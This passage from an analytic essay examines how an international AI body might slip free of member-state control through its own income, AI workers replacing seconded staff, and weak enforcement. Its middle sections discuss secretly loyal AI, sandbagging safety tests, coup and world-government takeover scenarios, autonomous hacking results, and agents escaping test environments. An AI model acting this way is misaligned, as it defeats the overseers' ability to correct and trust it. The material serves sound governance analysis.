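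Italy has already done something like this to a company. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in the country. Although Italy was only one of its many markets, OpenAI changed its privacy information and added age checks before restoring the service about four weeks later.

The last row of the table gives rough numbers for this kind of pressure. The boycott removes 30 of the body's 110 in revenue and saves 5 in running costs, because the body has fewer users to serve. This turns a surplus of 20 into a shortfall of 5. A member whose government, companies and citizens bought about a quarter of the body's output could therefore make it need outside money again. A small member could not do this alone, so, as with the UN's dues, the largest economies would have most of the leverage and the weaker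 members would need to act together.

Blocking would also deprive the state of the service, so how credible its threat is depends on whether it could buy comparable AI elsewhere.

The body might not be free to keep the surplus either. Under MacAskill's profit-sharing rule, the leadership would have no large reserve unless the shareholders agreed to leave one. States that held shares could demand a large payout, so that the body had to ask them to fund its next model. This might be a stronger check than dues, since members would be taking money the body had already earned and would not have to persuade their own parliaments to spend more. Private investors would want profits too, and might care little about the treaty's wider purposes. The check would work only if the members agreed on the payout, which would be difficult if they were divided.

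Borrowing would make the body depend on lenders as well. If it were 25 short, it could sell bonds, as the World Bank does, but lenders might be wary. Chips lose value quickly, and a model that leads the market this year may be obsolete before a ten-year bond falls due. Lenders would probably ask member states for a guarantee, at least until the body had been steadily profitable for years, and each state that gave one would gain a claim to be consulted. This argument assumes lenders would treat the body like the World Bank, but they might lend to a monopoly supplier of advanced AI without a guarantee. Even then, the body's cash would sit in banks that must obey governments.

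The previous section's illustrative scores assumed that frontier AI would reduce the concentration of control over the body's money from 3 to 1. A score of 1 would be fair if sales were spread over many countries and no single country could stop them. If one member accounted for a third of sales, or if the body needed a few rich states to guarantee its debts, a score of 2 would be closer. The members as a group would then have lost some of their financial control, but a few would have kept more of it than the rest.

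### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists have asked a similar question about rentier states, which get much of their income from selling a natural resource such as oil, usually to foreigners, and so need little tax from their own people. The argument is that taxpayers can demand a say in return for paying, so rulers who can live on oil money don't have to bargain with them. The American withholding of 1986 fits the pattern, since a contributor used its payments to get more say over the budget. An organisation that didn't need the money could have refused to give it that say.

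Researchers dispute whether oil makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross (*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011) objected that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. They compared each country with its own past over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian.

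Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began around the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, having oil in the ground matters less than who keeps the profits. For an AI body, the equivalent question is whether the leadership could keep the surplus or had to hand it to the members.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil argument to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will earn their income from machines and have less reason to invest in people or listen to them. This forecast rests on an analogy and concerns rulers and citizens, so applying it to an international body means putting member states in the place of the citizens.

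The comparison with oil states is weak in places. Unlike an oil state, an AI body would have no police or army of its own. Oil can stay in the ground for decades and remain useful, but an AI model loses much of its value when a better one appears, so the body would have to keep spending to maintain its income. Oil exporters sell mainly to foreigners, who have little interest in how the exporters treat their own people. An AI body would sell largely to the states on its board, which would give those states a second way to put pressure on it.

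Norway is the usual counterexample to the rentier argument. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. If the order matters for an AI body too, its members would do better to agree on who keeps the profits, and on any limits to its spending, before it sells its first model.

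## Replacing national experts with AI workers

An international body with its own income can hire staff without asking governments for money, but the staff still come from its member states. Many of them expect to return home one day, and any of them can refuse to do what the leadership asks. If AI systems did their work, member states would lose this check on the body, which they have even when they don't fund it.

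### How staff tie a body to its members

The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. It also asks the Secretary-General to recruit from as many countries as possible, and governments compete for the posts. For a few thousand professional posts in the UN Secretariat, each member state has a target range for how many of its nationals hold them. Budget contributions have a 55 per cent weight in setting that range, membership 40 per cent and population 5 per cent, so a country that pays more can expect more posts for its nationals.

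Secondment, unlike a quota, gives a government a hold over its nationals once they have the job, because the government lends them for a fixed term and takes them back afterwards. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract run out that December, and its staff tribunal upheld the decision, partly because a seconded official could not expect a new contract without his government's consent.

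Seconded experts also pass information to their governments. An engineer on loan from Japan to an AI body might know that a training run was larger than the board had approved, and could tell the Japanese government long before an auditor found out. Japan could then threaten to recall its engineers. A member state could not recall an AI worker, and would learn from it only what the body's leadership allowed.

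Staff can also oppose their leaders without a government's backing. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq, resigned in 1998 in protest at the sanctions on the country, which lasted until 2003. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, his departure fed public anxiety about AI. Neither could stop what he objected to, but each drew outsiders' attention to it. A board that gets most of its information from the leadership needs staff who are willing to object publicly.

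Job security affects whether staff dare to speak up. Staff on the short contracts that Ege and Bauer linked to voluntary funding have reason to please both the donor who pays for the post and the manager who can decline to renew it. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2025), which audits the UN system, is concerned that some donor conditions may harm organisations' independence. An AI body that paid salaries out of its own sales could protect its staff from pressure from donors, but they would be just as exposed to pressure from its leadership.

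Some of these ties might be no loss to members, because officials who owe their careers to one government can serve it at the others' expense. An AI worker with no career to protect might obey the Charter's rule better than a seconded official does, but that depends on whose instructions it follows.

### Loyal machines in place of people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It starts from the fact that even a dictator relies on other people, such as soldiers, officials and workers. As an example, Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that after a military coup in Ghana, so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was run that the soldiers ended up handing power back.

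AI that surpassed human experts could do their jobs. Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a leading project builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers say these would slow the work, and the project ends up with a workforce that will do unethical things if they are lawful. It would probably also be hard to specify what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law.

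The loyalty could also be secret, with an AI system appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. This would be hard to arrange today, because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. A chief executive whose researchers were all obedient AI systems would have no such colleagues. He could order the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but say the deception is still basic and easy to discover.

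Exclusive access to the best systems would make both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. As models become more dangerous, a project will probably let fewer employees use them without restrictions, but its chief executive could insist on an exemption. Once AI did the research, no human researcher would need access. The chief executive could then conceal how capable the systems were and order a secretly loyal model to underperform in safety tests. Auditors would struggle to detect this if their own AI was weaker than his.

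All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, as the authors say. Much of it also requires governments and armies to have adopted such systems. Their remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the best models.

### From a head of state to a director-general

The closest case to an international body in *AI-Enabled Coups* is a fictional scenario. In 2030 the United States combines its frontier AI development into one project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy those systems and cannot detect the hidden loyalty. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

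The early part of this story could easily happen in a body that had a monopoly on advanced AI. Reeves is an appointed head with a broad mandate, and his overseers understand his systems less well than he does, as could be true of a director-general. A rule that AI workers must follow any legal instruction might restrain them even less in an international body, because treaties usually protect such bodies from national courts. The workers would judge whether an instruction is legal mainly by the treaty and the body's internal rules, which the leadership would interpret from day to day.

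The head of an international body would find it much harder to seize power than a head of state would. A head of state already has an army, a police force and a territory, and can seize power by turning these forces against the people who are supposed to control them. The head of an international body starts with none of these. To get an army, the head would need member states to buy military systems from the body without finding out whom the systems obeyed. The head would also begin with less freedom than most company chiefs, serving a fixed term under a board of governments that have their own intelligence services.

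But a director-general could escape control without taking over a country. He would only need the laboratory to keep working after the board dismissed him. Davidson's explanation of military coups, taken from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, is useful here. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making everyone expect them to win. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army can be enough if the other soldiers do not know that most of their colleagues oppose the plot.

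A disputed dismissal might work the same way. Engineers, banks and data-centre operators would each want to obey whoever they expected the others to obey. The board would usually have the advantage, because they would all learn from its vote at the same time who was in charge. If AI workers had replaced the engineers, the director-general would need to win over far fewer people, but he would still need the banks, the power company and the host state's police, none of whom would work for him. This analogy suggests that AI workers would make it easier to defy a dismissal, though still not easy.

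An international staff also changes who might plant a secret loyalty in the models. The paper describes the leaders of AI projects as the most likely culprits, but it also mentions government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. An international laboratory would employ people with ties to many governments, so a member state might make the models loyal to itself and gain control over the body. Engineers from rival countries would have good reason to check each other's work, but that protection would shrink as AI replaced them.

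### How much of a laboratory's work AI does now

Nobody has measured how far AI could replace the staff of an international laboratory. The best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of it is about the companies themselves.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it at AL5.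 Anthropic used its own models to rate its internal records, so the rise is more informative than the exact figure.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which systems to release.

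Estimates of how much AI speeds up research have risen during 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's data. Its main estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

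The two findings are closer than they look. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain from 1 to 2, it contributes a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which is still below Anthropic's twofold mark. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

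Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details could help others go faster. An international board could face the same problem, since the leadership could cite security to withhold the evidence from its own members.

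Staff opinion is a poor substitute for that evidence. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

Even if AI doubles an expert's speed, the body still needs that expert. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps them and rarely makes contributions of its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

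### Which ties would loosen first

Recruitment seems likely to shrink before anyone loses a job. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that this happened between January 2025 and June 2026, while the technical teams kept growing. The company was also changing in other ways, so AI may not be the only cause.

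HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its customers, which suggest a similar order. Employees had lost their jobs because of AI at only two of the organisations, while about two-thirds said they had reduced hiring because of it.

An AI body would therefore probably first cut the posts of young engineers on loan from member states. Quotas would not prevent this, because a country that kept its 5 per cent share of the staff would have 50 people in a body of 1,000 but only five in a body of 100. The country would also have fewer people at home who had learned how a frontier laboratory works, and might later struggle to find anyone able to check one.

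Senior reviewers could become more powerful for a time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now holds up work at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80 per cent of a laboratory's work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old pace. The laboratory as a whole becomes about 3.6 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.08)), and human work now takes up 71 per cent of the total time. A few reviewers who refused to approve a model could stop almost everything, so the member states that seconded them would have more leverage than before.

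The leadership would also have a strong reason to automate the reviewing. Anthropic already relies on AI for much of its monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. In a body that worked this way, human reviewers would see only the cases the AI selected, and whoever controlled that selection would largely control what the member states learned.

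In the illustrative scores given earlier, the importance of expert staff fell from 3 to 1 once the body had frontier AI, on the assumption that future models could do most experts' work. For the systems of late 2026, a 2 seems closer, because people still choose the research and correct the agents. The lowest of the three scores would then stay at 2, so the members' leverage through staff would be weaker but would not yet have dropped a level.

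Even if AI learned to choose and check its own research, the body would still need a few people to sign contracts, answer to courts and, at least until robots can do the repairs, replace failed chips. The technicians and guards at a data centre would probably be citizens of the host state, and might work for a local contractor. The last people able to stop the machines could therefore be people most member states had no say in choosing.

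## Enforcing decisions without members' police and armies

Even a body that needed very few human staff would have to get governments to obey it. International bodies usually make rules and leave states to enforce them, so a government can often defeat a decision it dislikes by doing nothing. This is true even of the UN Security Council, which has more formal power than any other international body. The UN Charter lets the Council order states to cut trade, transport and communications with a country, and lets it decide on a blockade or a war. But the Council has no customs officers or ships, so Article 48 leaves members to carry out its decisions.

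### The forces the UN never received

The Charter's drafters wanted the Council to have troops it could call on. In Article 43, every member promised to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available, on terms each would settle in a special agreement with the Council. More than eighty years later, no member has concluded such an agreement.

According to *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024), the Council in 1946 asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members, to work out the terms on which members would supply forces. The committee agreed on 25 of 41 proposed articles but split over how much each country should give. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in strength and composition because it feared that unequal ones would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted each country to give what suited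 its means, and the United States argued that smaller countries could never match the large ones. When interest revived in the 1990s, Russia was the keenest of the five, and the United States and Britain held back. Levin also cites a simpler explanation for the failure, that governments did not want to give up control of their own soldiers.

The Council now authorises countries that volunteer instead, as it did for the wars in Korea, Kuwait and Libya and for a security mission to Haiti in 2023. The UN also negotiates for peacekeeping troops afresh each time. Article 44 would have given countries that supplied forces under Article 43 a vote on how the Council used those forces. Today's volunteers have no such right, and in July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors of peacekeepers sat on the Council. A contributor's main way to object to a mission is to withhold its troops.

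States would not hand over troops to the UN Security Council, where five of them had a veto, so they seem unlikely to give any to an AI laboratory. This is an argument by analogy, but it suggests that the body would have to enforce its decisions itself with AI or keep asking its members to do so.

### Finding breaches and withstanding force

Enforcement involves detecting breaches, punishing them and resisting anyone who uses force in return. AI would probably help most with detection. If the body had banned unapproved training runs, its AI systems could compare satellite images of building sites with chip sales, shipping records and electricity use for every country every day.

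However, governments hold many of those records. A satellite image may show a large building with a lot of cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, the body would need inspectors or monitoring devices in the building, and the host state would have to let them in.

Members can also stop a body from monitoring violations. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the next month. The leadership of a body that controlled frontier AI could continue this kind of monitoring with very few people and little money. But governments would still have to believe the findings before they acted on them, and a government that did not want to act could say that it did not trust the AI's analysis.

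The leadership might be tempted to get the evidence by hacking a government's computers. MacAskill's draft treaty penalises non-members for cyberattacks on members, so the body would be doing what it punished others for, and its members might well fear being hacked too.

AI could do much less against physical force. It could defend the body's networks and perhaps warn of a raid, but software cannot physically defend a building. If a host state sent police to seize a data centre, the body would need guards willing to fight them or another state willing to help. Armed robots might one day replace the guards, although a host state would have good reason to forbid them.

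### Shutting a country out of the AI trade

MacAskill's draft treaty includes an unusually specific punishment. Non-members lose several benefits unless they are "in good standing", which means they have verifiably not trained models above the treaty's computing limit without permission and have not attacked member countries. The treaty does not specify who would withhold each benefit, so the right-hand column is an inference.

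| Benefit of good standing | Who would have to withhold it |
|---|---|
| Paid access to the body's models | The body |
| A share of the profits | The body, and the banks that hold its money |
| Trade in AI-related and AI-made products | Customs offices, licensing authorities and courts in each trading country |
| A promise that nobody will use AI to violate the country's sovereignty | The body, and member states with armies and intelligence services |
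| A fair share of newly valuable resources | Whoever controls the resources |

The body could refuse access to its models without help from states, though this would hurt only a country that had come to rely on them. A ban on AI-related trade might do much more damage, because it could cover most trade once companies used AI to design most of their goods. But the body could not apply the ban itself. Each government would have to define the banned goods, write the ban into its law and prosecute its own exporters for breaking it. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a pump whether an AI system designed it. AI might pick out suspicious cargoes from shipping records, but state officials would still have to stop them.

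The leadership could not lawfully impose the sanction by itself either. Under Forethought's draft, declaring a country out of good standing is a "major decision", and so is enforcing the body's agreements. The treaty text requires two-thirds of the votes for such decisions, and votes are allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the threshold.

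Shares that companies buy carry no votes, however, so the threshold could be lower in practice. If companies held 13 per cent, a two-thirds majority of the remaining 87 would be 58, and the United States would need only 6 more points. According to MacAskill's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree, but the treaty text omits this condition. Without it, the United States and a few close allies might be able to shut out a country over the objections of most founders. Those founders' customs officers would then have to enforce a ban that their governments had opposed.

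### The argument for a de facto world government

The body's need for customs officers and soldiers assumes that AI gives it no comparable power of its own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) questions that assumption. Its argument that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government has four steps:

1. **The project controls the AI's instructions.** Somebody has to write the constitution or model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including when the document is unclear or needs changing. This step assumes that developers can make AGI follow such a document.
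2. **A large intelligence explosion follows.** AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
3. **The project gains a decisive strategic advantage.** The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Forethought's examples include automating over 99 per cent of the economy, building an army very rapidly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and sabotaging rival projects.
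4. **The project decides what happens next.** It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but nobody could make it do so.

Forethought labels the examples speculative and published the essay as unfinished work from a line of research its author does not plan to continue. The outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can operate without outsiders, none of which is known. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely and thinks the evidence cannot rule out an extreme one. It also says that bottlenecks could slow progress, that competitors could soon catch up and that existing governments could handle the changes without much difficulty.

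A private company is the type of project least likely to end up as a government, because its own state can watch it and take it over. A single country's project would not face that check, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until they received the model weights. Forethought thinks such threats are less likely to succeed against a group of governments, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include the whole chip supply chain.

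All of those strengths belong to the member states, so the body would be relying on its members' armies and factories just when it was supposed to be outgrowing them. The first step also gives control of the AI to the board, where the members sit. If the board kept that control, the result would be a world government run by a group of states. For the leadership to rule instead, the AI would have to obey the leadership and not the board, for example through a secret loyalty. In his draft, MacAskill treats constraints on the model specification as another major decision and says they should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one person or country.

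Others doubt that people would remain in charge. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader of Forethought's essay argued that an AI built to reject anything that would overthrow human rule would itself have taken over.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

The most common objection to the third step is that new technology spreads slowly. A discovery does not change an economy until people have built factories, obtained permits, trained workers and found customers. If automating the economy took ten years, other governments would have that long to respond. A defender of the argument would answer that superintelligence could do much of this work itself, and that human slowness causes many of the delays. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the delay is physical or legal.

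Rivals might also be too close behind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Even a six-month lead might be enough to dominate the world if AI made progress ten times faster for the leader alone, because those six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. The project would also have no close rivals under a plan such as MacAskill's, as long as governments enforced its monopoly.

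Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only two, the United States and Britain, are among the founders in MacAskill's proposal. Several of the nine keep missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and can stay at sea for months. To disarm these states without bloodshed, the project would have to stop every weapon at about the same time, and a single mistake could destroy a city. States that expected an attempt might strike before the project was strong enough to disarm them. Forethought itself warns that the prospect of a world government could drive outsiders to drastic action, including military strikes. A superintelligence might find a way round nuclear deterrence, but nobody can test this in advance.

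An army also takes time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project has 10,000 military robots and needs a million. That requires about 6.6 doublings. If its factories double the total every six months, the project needs more than three years, and other states will notice the buildup. If they double it every month, it needs less than seven months. Even at that rate, the factories would stand on some state's territory and need metal, power and parts from suppliers. The project could save time by getting control of weapons that states already own, as Reeves does in the fictional coup, but governments would first have to put its software into those weapons.

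### What tests of AI hacking have found

Breaking into computer networks needs no factories, and it is the part of this argument that has been measured most directly. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and records how often a model completes an entire attack without human help. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model and for a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

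| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

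The first two networks were small and had no active defenders. The models also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December, was supposed to be much harder, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The fastest run cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that AISI had not seen a model do this kind of original security research on its earlier ranges.

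The result has limits because Zero Energy was a small network without cloud services or real users. It had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond, and some standard Windows defences were off. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

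OpenAI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, so an ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the result. An AI body, however, could disable the safeguards on its own models. The absence of defenders matters more, because many of the governments that the body might want to coerce have security agencies, and those agencies will have AI too.

### Why breaking in is not the same as coercion

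In several incidents during 2026, AI agents left their test environments and entered real systems, including those of Australia's health ministry and US government departments, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. These incidents do not show that a developer could choose a government, break into its most important systems on demand and make it change a policy.

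Deliberate attacks can also do serious harm without winning a concession. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services on the fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible. To win a concession, an attacker has to make a demand, and the victim has to believe that giving in will stop the harm. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about military threats in the 1960s.

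The victim of a cyberattack can also recover. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it by hand at the substations within hours, and Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia. An attack also reveals a weakness that the victim can repair, so the attacker may need a new way in each time. Repeated threats would be more credible than they were in 2015 if a frontier model could keep finding new weaknesses faster than people could repair them, but nobody has shown a model doing this against a defended government.

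Retaliation would be a particular problem for an international body, because its data centres have known addresses and its staff can be arrested. A small member state with weak defences and no data centres might give in to a private threat, especially if it doubted that others would help. A large state could answer with its own hackers, courts or police, and a state hosting the data centres could cut off their electricity.

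## Replacing state consent with results and public support

An AI body that could not force governments to obey it might still convince citizens that their governments should. A prime minister who defied a popular body would then have to answer to voters. The body's legitimacy, which until then had come only from states, would also come from public support.

### What states give by signing a treaty

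An international body gets its legal powers from its treaty, which binds a state only once that state has ratified it under its own constitution. A government that negotiates a treaty cannot always get it ratified. President Woodrow Wilson led the effort to create the League of Nations, but the US Senate rejected the treaty and the United States never joined.

Judges hold international bodies to the powers that states gave them, though they sometimes recognize powers that a founding treaty doesn't mention. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because states had put the WHO in charge of health and the legality of weapons lay outside that task. In 1949 the same court found that the UN could claim compensation for the murder of its mediator Folke Bernadotte. The Charter did not mention such claims, but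 the UN needed this power to do its work. An AI body might gain small extra powers by similar reasoning, but it would be very unlikely to gain the right to govern people whose states had refused consent.

Consent can also be less free than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that a weak democracy has little choice about joining the World Trade Organization, because staying out would seriously harm it. A country might likewise join an AI body because it needed the service, not because its citizens approved of the body.

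### Participation and results

In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* (2012), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two grounds on which people accept an authority. Input legitimacy depends on how far those in charge respond to what people want, usually through elections and public debate. Output legitimacy depends on how well they serve the common interest.

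In his account, an authority needs legitimacy when people dislike its decisions, and it needs more when it asks for bigger sacrifices. People need little convincing to accept a free medical test. But if the body ordered a country to close its own AI laboratory, the people who worked there would want to know what gave it the right, and gratitude for the test might not be enough to make them accept the order.

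Buchanan and Keohane ask a different question. Whether people believe that an institution has the right to rule is a matter for pollsters, but the two authors want to know when it really has that right. They propose three standards for global institutions:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
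- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

An institution has a stronger claim the more of these standards it meets and the better it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane also treat the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights as normally necessary, though never sufficient. One democracy's objection is not decisive, since it might be objecting to a rule against its own unjust war.

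An AI body could do well on comparative benefit if its models were the best in the world. But under a plan like MAGIC, the ban on rivals would make this test too easy by removing the alternatives for comparison. Openness would be a harder requirement. Outsiders often cannot judge whether an institution meets the three standards, so Buchanan and Keohane would presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. An AI body's leaders could cite security to withhold that information from the public, as they could from the body's own board.

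### Appealing to the public over governments' heads

To gain popular authority, an international body would first provide something people notice, such as a cure, a free medical adviser or an annual payment. People would come to value the body for it. A government that defied the body would then risk losing the benefit, and its opponents could promise to restore it. This is conjecture, because no international organisation has completed the process, but there is evidence about parts of it.

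Cash would be the most visible benefit. Alaska saves part of its oil income in a public fund and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment, which left each person with $1,022. He abandoned his campaign for re-election two years later, and the winner had promised larger dividends. Walker had other troubles too, but the cut clearly lost him support. Alaska's politicians still paid less than the old formula would have given, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Voters punished a governor for cutting the dividend, but this gave the fund's managers no power over the state.

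An AI body would need enormous profits to do the same. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the roughly 760 million people in MacAskill's nine founding countries would cost $760 billion, more than ten times OpenAI's annual sales as reported in the press. The hypothetical $20 billion surplus used earlier would provide about $26 each. MacAskill's plan would pay profits to shareholders, so governments would receive much of the money and could take credit for passing it on.

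An international body may also get little credit for cures, because new medicines reach patients through national regulators and local hospitals. *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming* (Cruz and Schneider, 2017) found that mayors in the Philippines gained votes from a development programme partly funded by the World Bank, although they had no influence over which towns received the money. But *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) found that American spending on HIV treatment improved opinions of the United States in the countries that received it. An AI body that served people through an app with its own name on it might get credit more easily than the World Bank did.

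The UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, has tried to find support beyond a hostile government. The Reagan administration cut off its money when the United States was providing a quarter of its core budget. *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) recounts that the fund's staff doubled contributions from other donors within ten years. When the George W. Bush administration made new cuts, two American women asked 34 million Americans to make up the loss. The fund welcomed the gifts, opened fundraising offices and rallied the other donors on its board against the United States.

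UNFPA survived and grew, which shows that an organisation can outlast one powerful critic. But most of its money came from other governments, and its American supporters did not stop the Trump administration from cutting its funding again. UNFPA was among the 66 bodies the United States abandoned in January 2026.

### Whom people trust

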